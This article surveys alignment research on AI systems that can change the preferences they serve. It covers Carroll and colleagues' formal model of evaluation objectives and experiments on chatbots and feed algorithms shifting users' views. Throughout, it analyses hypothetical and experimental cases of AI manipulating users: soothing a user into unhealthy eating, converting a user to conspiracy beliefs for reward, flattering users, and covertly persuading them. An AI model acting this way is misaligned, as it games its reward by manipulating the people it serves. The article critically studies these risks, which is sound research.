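# How AI alignment proposals handle human preferences that the AI can change

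## Fixed, noisy and changeable preferences

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. Developers collect evidence of what people want, mostly by asking them to compare or rate a system's outputs, and then train the system to produce outputs that people would favour. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that the usual methods fix this evidence when it is collected, so the finished system works from a "static snapshot" while its users and the world change. An assistant that people talk to every day may be one cause of changes in what they want. Such an assistant can satisfy people by finding out what they want, or by leading them to want what it can easily supply.

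*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request for unhealthy food that she makes later. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant can refuse, as she first instructed, or order the food, as she now asks, but either choice overrides one of her instructions.

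In another version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. So it sets aside her original request and supports her routine unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. If surveyed at the end, she would give the assistant top marks, but at the start she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

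### Some terms

A preference is a person's ranking or valuation of outcomes. For example, Alice prefers good health to the pleasure of a burger. She also believes that salads will make her healthier. This is a belief about which action leads to which outcome, and she could lose it while keeping the preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues for a wider definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Under this definition, a system that changes someone's habits has changed their preferences, even if the person never thought about it.

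To train a system, developers need preferences in numerical form. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number, higher for what the person likes better. A policy is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and the horizon is the number of future steps over which its rewards add up. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

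where $R$ is the reward function, $H$ the horizon, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action the system takes there.

Alice's $R$ can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique outputs when applied to that person in their present state of mind. The output reflects hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs as well as preferences, and a technique based on the assumption that people act competently may output a reward for losing when applied to a weak chess player. Separating preferences from these other influences is hard in principle as well as in practice. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rational they are, unless the observer adds assumptions about what counts as rational. A change in a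 learned reward function may therefore reflect a new outlook on life or only a change in hunger.

### How preferences change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection, volition and the influence of other people as sources of preference change. Any of these could explain why Alice turned to fast food. She may have new information, such as a blood test that came back better than she feared. She may have learned something about her own tastes by going a month without fried food for the first time. Her concern for her health may have drifted. She may have adapted to her circumstances, because if every shop within reach sells burgers, life is easier for someone who likes them. She may have reflected and concluded that anxiety was driving her diet. She may even have set out to change her tastes, as people do when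 they take up an art to learn to appreciate it. Or somebody or something may have influenced her.

These causes overlap in practice because preferences and behaviour influence each other. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which people's preferences shape what they do, but behaviour often comes first and creates new preferences. People also tend to prefer activities they find easy, and the setting in which they choose affects what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence for this view in *Constructive Alignment*. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preference was weak. They favour a medical treatment when a doctor gives its survival rate, but less so when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. An assistant can therefore change preferences without arguing for anything, by making one option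 easier to choose so that people pick it out of habit and come to prefer it, and even asking people what they want can influence them slightly.

A changed belief is the easiest of these changes for an assistant to handle. Suppose Alice drinks a bottled smoothie every morning because she thinks it contains little sugar, then reads the label and stops. She wanted less sugar all along and would have stopped earlier had she known. The assistant can therefore go by what she would choose if she knew the facts, which is the same before and after she reads the label. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this alignment with informed preferences. They think it can also apply to people who are discovering their own tastes, assuming those tastes already existed, and perhaps to people whose preferences change through reflection.

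It cannot account for what they call genuine value change. If Alice simply comes to care less about a long life and more about a pleasant one, her new preferences are no better or worse informed than her old ones. Some economists have denied that such changes occur. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and that apparent changes in them reflect changed circumstances. They explained heroin addiction as demand for an underlying good, euphoria, which past use makes harder to produce. If they were right, genuine value change would not occur. But an ingenious enough theorist can fit a stable taste to almost any behaviour by adding hidden goods, so the fit does not show that the person's basic wants stayed the same. This makes the theory a weak basis for designing an assistant that may be changing those wants.

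The soothing assistant could fall on either side of this line. It gave Alice a false belief if it persuaded her that fast food is harmless, but the facts don't settle whether it was wrong to make her care less while leaving her beliefs alone.

### Three ways to model a preference

An alignment method can treat preferences as fixed, noisy or changeable by the AI. In a small example, an assistant orders Alice a salad or a burger each evening, and she values a salad evening at 1 and a burger evening at 0.

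On the fixed treatment those numbers never change, and Alice's answers report them exactly. The assistant asks once and orders salad from then on.

In the noisy treatment, the numbers still never change, but Alice's choices reveal them imperfectly. The most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected value of that choice to the person. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost never picks the worse option. With $\beta = 1$, Alice picks the salad on 73% of evenings. An assistant that watched her choose ten times would see a majority of burgers about 3 times in 100, and would draw the wrong conclusion. After a hundred choices, the chance of that mistake is less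 than one in a million. More data therefore corrects for random noise. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, people also err in systematic ways, and if the model leaves those out, more data will only make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer.

When someone's judgment changes, the new answer alone doesn't show whether their preference changed or the answer was noisy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session contained 60 such pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair around 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often on pairs with more trade-offs. These results alone roughly match the noisy model,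 which also predicts that answers change most often when the choice is close.

Other results fit it less well. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least steady participants, prediction errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

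In that study, the preferences shifted without any AI system pushing them. In the endogenous treatment, the process that serves the preferences also partly produces them. Suppose the assistant can attach a soothing message to its order, and one such message turns health-minded Alice into carefree Alice, who values a burger evening at 3 and a salad evening at 0. Over ten evenings, ordering salads without comment earns 10. Soothing her and ordering burgers earns 0 on the first evening, while she is still health-minded, and 3 on each of the other nine, for a total of 27. Training that adds up her satisfaction as she feels it at the time will therefore favour soothing her, even though health-minded Alice would score the same ten burger evenings at 0.

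More data does not resolve the problem when the AI can change the preferences it is measuring. Two assistants, one silent and one soothing, could each check their model of Alice by letting her choose her own dinner on thousands of evenings. The silent assistant might find that she picks salad 73% of the time, and the soothing one that she picks burgers 95% of the time. Both estimates would be accurate for Alice as each assistant encounters her, and more evenings would only narrow the error bars. An experiment comparing the two would reveal the effect of the soothing message, which is worth knowing, but developers who knew that effect and both sets of preferences exactly would still have to decide which set should count. Carroll and colleagues make the same point more generally with a model of changing reward functions, in which the difficulty remains even with full knowledge of the person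 and of how the person changes. The comparison of 27 with 10 is also less certain than it looks, because it adds carefree Alice's points to health-minded Alice's as if both used the same scale, which her choices cannot establish.

An assistant can also change preferences when nothing in its training favours doing so. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a person's values as a point moved by four forces: the person's own exploration, the pull of neighbours, learning from the surroundings, and the pull of an AI assistant. The assistant's estimate of the person's values lags behind the real ones, and its influence draws the person towards that estimate. Suppose only the assistant's pull acts on Alice, who has just moved from 0 (carefree) to 1 (health-minded) while the estimate is still at 0. If at each step she moves a fifth of the way towards the estimate, and the estimate moves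 a tenth of the way towards her, the two converge at one third. Alice has lost two thirds of her change, and the assistant's estimate of her is now correct. A developer who tracked only the estimate's accuracy would see steady improvement. The model assumes this pull, and uses a single number to represent everything from how closely the assistant sticks to its estimate to how persuasive it is. Experiments would have to measure how strongly real assistants pull.

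Two questions therefore apply to any alignment proposal. Whose judgment, at what time, is the target? And can the AI's actions change it? When Alice changes her mind unaided, the difficulty is whether to follow her earlier or later judgment. When she changes it because the assistant soothed her, a further difficulty is that the assistant itself moved the target. A proposal can prevent the AI from influencing the target and still choose a poor one. If the target is a questionnaire that Alice filled in before she ever used the assistant, the assistant can't change it, but neither can Alice if she later finds a good reason to eat differently.

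## Experiments on how AI use changes what people want

Researchers have run randomized experiments with chatbots and social media feeds, and in most of them people's stated preferences changed. The changes were mostly small, and some may be changes of belief or noise in the answers rather than changes in what people want.

### A change of preference or of belief

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether a single conversation affects people's choice between confiding in an AI and confiding in a person. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the next) and the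 human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. Among the 944 people analysed, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said afterwards that they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

Most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and became more willing to do it again, rather than from AI drawing people in. By the counts that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one at the start, and that share was almost unchanged after the chat. Among the people assigned to a human, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This before-and-after comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and every participant had a conversation of some kind. The comparison between the two groups is more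 reliable, and it holds both for people who had first chosen an AI and for those who had first chosen a human.

The chats also changed people's beliefs. On seven-point scales, people who chatted with an AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, and its freedom from judgment 0.52 points higher. People who chatted with a human found the listener 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, but no more supportive. Expectations about support and judgment were the best predictors of which partner people chose at the start. So a person who had always wanted to feel understood and not judged could switch partners just by learning which one provides this, much as Alice gave up her smoothie after reading the label. Shi and colleagues asked people before the chat how much each quality mattered to them. Asking again afterwards would have helped to show whether the chat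 changed what people wanted from a partner or only their beliefs about which partner would provide it.

A preference stated right after a chat may also fade quickly. In a longer trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On the first and last days, they marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, with more than one choice allowed. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of conversation, and the results differed sharply by type.

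| Conversation topic | Chose an AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of non-personal conversation changed almost nothing, so familiarity with chatbots in general does not explain the shift. A change in belief still could. People who discussed their troubles with ChatGPT found out how it responds to troubles, and the non-personal group did not. The drop in choosing a human is harder to explain this way, since nothing in the trial taught people that their friends were poor listeners. But people may have marked the options by comparing them, and someone who comes to think better of the chatbot may stop marking "human" without thinking any less of people. (In the open-ended group, the drop was not reliably larger than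 in the non-personal group.)

ChatGPT's manner may also have mattered. The more often it validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose an AI at the end. But the researchers did not control how often it did this, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided more and so received more validation.

The trial had no group without a chatbot. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 met the requirements for the final analysis, mostly by keeping up with the daily tasks and surveys. Shi and colleagues also point out that they recorded whom people said they would talk to, not whom they later confided in.

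### Moral ratings and regression to the mean

A rating of how wrong an action is is better evidence of a person's values than a choice of listener. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change such ratings. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and showed each of them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. For four scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to shift the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk, for example about cats and dogs.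 Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenarios again.

In those 47 people, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios on which the chatbot argued for strictness, which only 26 of them had, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control scenarios went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38, a change small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved moved less consistently, and two weeks later the overall difference from the control scenarios had disappeared.

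This design is weak because the first rating determined the direction of persuasion. Ratings are noisy, as Keswani and colleagues found when people answered the same kidney question differently on different days. Suppose someone who would usually give the manager a 7 happens to give an 8. The next rating will probably be lower, even if the chatbot has no effect. Likewise, a higher rating will probably follow an unusually low first one. This regression to the mean shifts ratings in the same direction as the persuasion. The average of the control scenarios can hide it, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up cancel out.

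Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the control scenarios into those initially rated above 5 and those rated below. During the five-minute chat, neither group's ratings changed reliably, while the ratings under persuasion did. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell, but the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change. They conclude that the persuasion lasted and that regression to the mean does not explain it.

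The second comparison does not support that conclusion well. If high ratings fall within two weeks without any persuasion, some or all of the drop in the persuaded ratings might have happened anyway, and the chatbot might only have made it happen sooner. Settling this would require comparing the whole change from first rating to follow-up in the persuaded scenarios with the same change in control scenarios that started equally high, but the reply compares only the second rating with the follow-up.

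The evidence for an immediate effect is better, but it doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded people. Discussing the manager for five minutes may lead someone to think again and choose a more moderate number without being persuaded, while someone who discussed cats and dogs can easily repeat their earlier number. Because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, persuasion and reconsideration predict the same result. Researchers could separate the two by choosing the direction of the argument at random for every scenario, or by adding a control chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side. A larger sample would also help, since the biggest shift is based on 26 people.

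Teng and colleagues also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

### Weeks of warm or flattering conversation

A chatbot can affect people's preferences even when it isn't instructed to persuade them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o chatbots. One group's chatbot was sycophantic, affirming whatever the user thought, another's was neutral, and the third's challenged the user's views. The fourth group had no chatbot. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

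At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 on a seven-point scale and the neutral group rated theirs at 5.70, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equal sources of advice, with a gap between the two that was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

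Of the results so far, the drop in satisfaction looks most like a change in the reward function, since people had as much company as before but valued it less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised people's standards. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their chatbot. In the sycophantic group this lead was only 0.13 points, and the smaller lead statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. However, some people may have had worse conversations even though they spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic chat led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. That expectation is a belief about the other person, and it could make conversations with them worse.

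The researchers planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ reliably on three of the four main measures, including how well people felt understood by other humans. The researchers also chose topics where people were considering something unwise, so that flattery would make a difference. The effects may be weaker in everyday use.

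People can also want more of something without enjoying it more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmer, more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings of their own and took a personal interest in the user. In the first session, people found these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. Much of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants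 were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The month of conversations had no measurable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

A developer trying to learn what people want would get conflicting evidence. Users' ratings would show the warmer chatbot losing its appeal, while their sadness at parting would show them growing more attached to it.

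### Feed algorithms and political attitudes

Long before chatbots became popular, social media companies used algorithms to choose what people see, usually favouring posts predicted to get clicks, likes and viewing time. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithm may still have influenced users, because switching it off would not undo any lasting effects it had already had.

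In the summer of 2023, researchers ran an experiment on X without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other).

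Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. They still follow them after the algorithm is turned off, so they keep seeing the posts. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of people who had not. The new attitudes might therefore last because the exposure continues, and might fade if people cleared their lists of followed accounts.

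According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, the effects last after the algorithm is removed. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The people who lost the algorithm had already been using it, and no one knows what they thought before they started. They had also mostly stayed with X's default, while the chronological users had chosen their feed. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute. PsyPost (2026) quotes one of them, Philine Widmer, as saying that they had not expected such a one-sided result, which makes replication more important.

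Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 users. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

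*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. This effect is small, but the browser extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. The new rankings were still running when participants answered the last survey, so the experiment shows that an effect can persist during continued exposure, but not that it lasts after exposure ends.

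### Whether training on approval produces such changes

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how the system would behave. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed theirs to flatter, and Kirk and colleagues set the level of warmth. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues designed the rankings. The results are good evidence that AI systems can shift stated preferences, but they don't show whether a system trained on approval would learn to do so without anyone intending it, as Alice's assistant did.

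Some of the results suggest that training chatbots on user approval would at least reward sycophancy and warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to carry on with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. Because the warm chatbot's lead shrank over time in Kirk and colleagues' study, ratings of short conversations, which developers commonly use in training, overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. However, people liked moderately warm versions best, so training on approval would not increase warmth without limit.

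Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval could have caused this rise, or developers could have deliberately made their products friendlier. The month-long ChatGPT trial also couldn't isolate the effect of training on approval. OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings, but the trial had no comparison model trained without them.

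X's algorithm comes closest to a real case. The posts it showed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, and it changed what some users thought. But that change could be a side effect of selecting posts that attract attention. If posts by conservative activists attract attention, the algorithm will spread them whether or not the users they persuade become easier to engage. The measure of approval also matters. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall. A system trained on time spent would have learned to favour those rankings, while one trained on reported experience might have learned to avoid them.

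To test directly whether training on users' ratings makes a model change what people want, researchers would train only one of two copies of the same model on those ratings. Randomly chosen people would then use one copy or the other for several weeks while researchers tracked what they wanted. If the copy trained on ratings changed people more, that training would be the cause, but the change could still be a by-product of pleasing them in the moment. To find out whether training rewards the change itself, the researchers would also have to compare models trained to maximize the rating of one conversation with models trained to maximize the total over many months. Making a user easier to please next month would raise only the total.

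## A formal model in which the AI can change the person's preferences

Training can reward an AI system for making a user easier to please, depending on whether the system is scored by the user's preferences at the start, at the end, or at each moment along the way. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), to compare these choices.

### The parts of the model

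An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. At each step, the world is in some state $s$ and the AI system takes an action $a$. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a single reward function scores the step. The reward function represents everything the person wants, and the AI's actions cannot change it.

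A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so one action can change both the world and the person. There is also a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state. Each function can score any step, including steps that the person lives through in a different cognitive state. A sober man may have a firm view about whether his friends should give him his car keys when he is drunk, and once drunk he may hold the opposite view about the same evening.

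In the main example, an AI system decides each evening whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a believer, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. Nothing outside Bob's head changes, so only his cognitive state matters.

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Believer Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

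The scores for doing nothing come from another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while believer Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it maximizes the expected total of $R_\theta$ over all steps. For natural Bob, the optimal policy is never to show conspiracies, and for believer Bob it is always to show them. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Different scores alone do not make a problem ambiguous. If believer Bob gave 50 to an evening of conspiracies and 60 to an evening without them, his scores would still differ from natural Bob's, but the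 same policy would be optimal for both.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether the system changed Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume the system can always do nothing, and their baseline is a policy of doing nothing at every step. A policy influences Bob if it makes any sequence of his cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences him, so there is no incentive if doing nothing ties for best.

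This definition includes accidental influence. Suppose a developer rewarded the system only for being unpredictable. The best policy would choose at random, so it would show Bob conspiracies about half the time and turn him into a believer, even though his opinions don't affect the reward. Narrower definitions count only cases where the system scores higher because it changed the person. The broad definition is useful for systems like X's feed algorithm, whose political influence may have been a by-product. But it also covers a music teacher whose pupils come to love Bach, so finding an influence incentive does not show that anything is wrong.

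### Three ways to score Bob's evenings

The developer still has to decide which of Bob's reward functions to use for each evening. Three options are

$$\text{real-time: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}, \qquad \text{initial: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}, \qquad \text{final: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}.$$

Real-time evaluation scores each evening using Bob's cognitive state at the start of that evening. Initial evaluation scores every evening using his cognitive state at the start of the first evening, and final evaluation uses his cognitive state after the last one. The table assumes Bob starts in his natural state and gives the total score for showing him conspiracies every evening, then for doing nothing every evening.

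| Evenings | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 / 10 | −100 / 10 | 100 / 10 |
| 2 | 0 / 20 | −200 / 20 | 200 / 20 |
| 3 | 100 / 30 | −300 / 30 | 300 / 30 |
| 10 | 800 / 100 | −1,000 / 100 | 1,000 / 100 |

Under real-time evaluation, natural Bob gives the first evening of conspiracies −100. He is then a believer and gives each later evening 100, so the total over $H$ evenings is $100H - 200$. Doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two evenings it is better to leave him alone, but from three evenings on it is better to convert him, because he objects only once and approves every evening after that. Mixed policies do worse. Each evening of delay earns 10 and gives up 100, and a believer gives −100 to any evening without conspiracies. (If natural Bob gave 0 rather than 10 to an evening without conspiracies, the two policies would tie over two evenings, and the influence incentive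 would still begin at three.)

Under initial evaluation, natural Bob scores all the evenings, and the best policy never shows him conspiracies.

Final evaluation favours converting Bob even when there is only one evening. If the system shows him conspiracies, he ends the evening as a believer and scores it at 100. If it does nothing, he remains natural Bob and scores the evening at 10. Over more evenings, the believer also approves of the first one, which natural Bob would have scored at −100. Final evaluation has a plausible motivation, since people often judge an experience better in hindsight, but it lets the system choose which preferences the person will have when looking back. Alice's soothing assistant would get the highest score in the same way.

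Some people might accept the result of real-time evaluation. If each moment matters only as the person experiences it, then Bob has one bad evening and nine good ones, which may be a fair exchange. But the total, like the one for Alice's ten dinners, assumes a common scale, and Carroll and colleagues note that even adding scores across time is contested. People who defend real-time evaluation might answer that natural Bob's −100 was too mild, and that if he dreaded becoming a believer, he should have given the first evening a worse score. A score below −800 would have protected him over ten evenings, and one below −8,900 over a hundred. But if natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, believer Bob may raise his in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

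In another example, real-time evaluation leads the AI to act against a preference that the person always holds. In one cognitive state, the person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In the other, which influence brings about, the scores are 25 and 20, so the person still prefers being left alone by 5 points. Yet over ten steps the best policy influences the person at every step but the last and earns 185, compared with 50 for doing nothing, because all the scores are higher in the influenced state. The person may really be better off in that state if the scores measure wellbeing, but scores learned from people's ratings may be higher only because the person has become a more generous rater.

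### Reward lock-in

Initial evaluation protects natural Bob only because he started out natural. If the developer had learned his preferences after he became a believer, the best policy would show him conspiracies every evening. By the definition above, the system would be influencing him even though his views would not change, because he would have returned to his natural state after the first evening if the system had done nothing. If a friend talked him out of the theories, the best policy would be to convert him back, although he would then score that at −100.

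Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, and apply it to one person using one system. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorses at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. Asking him again later may not help, because if the chatbot has kept his preferences from changing, he will probably ask for more of the same.

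A system can also lock in preferences by restricting what people do. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and delivering either one makes the person enjoy that task more. Suppose a player who likes only delivering plates wanders to the far side of the kitchen and could bring back an onion with almost no extra effort, which would help the team's score. Delivering it would move the player's preferences halfway towards onions. A robot that optimizes the player's initial preferences would have an incentive to block the onions. A robot that optimizes real-time enjoyment would have an incentive to block the plates until the player started delivering onions, because each soup offers three onion deliveries to enjoy and only one plate delivery.

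### The unhappy poet

Carroll and colleagues show that initial evaluation can lead an AI to push people away from their initial preferences, even though it ignores whatever they come to want later. They adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left to himself, he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then dislike living as one.

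By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to get him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as possible. He then rates every step −10. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the dislike of poetry that he inevitably develops by living as a poet, so the same policy would be best even if he rated every step −1,000.

In a similar example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that optimizes his initial preferences would therefore make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 under his initial preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and disappointed at missing his target.

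People may disagree about whether the assistant wronged Derek. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and some people would be grateful for the push. Carroll and colleagues think it seems wrong to keep someone permanently dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer holds, though they accept that readers may object to their verdicts. The point about incentives holds either way, because fixing the target at the start did not stop the assistant from changing him.

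Real-time evaluation would leave Derek alone. Under final evaluation, the best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops. His old ambition then returns, so he ends up approving of all the steps he spent disliking poetry. If converting Bob and pushing Derek into poetry are both mistakes, real-time evaluation makes the first, initial evaluation makes the second, and final evaluation makes both.

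Carroll and colleagues also examine five other objectives, including looking only one step ahead, using the preferences a person would have had without the AI, judging everything by one reward function, and requiring a policy to be no worse than doing nothing under every reward function. They find that each of the eight objectives can either lead to undesirable influence or be so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

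### Why the mathematics does not settle whose preferences count

Bob's cognitive state could instead be treated as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it. "Natural Bob sees conspiracies" and "believer Bob sees conspiracies" would then be different situations, each with its own reward. A reader used to ordinary decision processes may therefore suspect that the problem comes from the notation.

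The combined reward function must give a single score to the evening on which natural Bob first sees conspiracies, but natural Bob scores that evening −100 and believer Bob scores it 100. Choosing −100 because that is Bob's opinion at the time amounts to choosing real-time evaluation without arguing for it. A developer who has no rule for choosing the score has not answered the original question.

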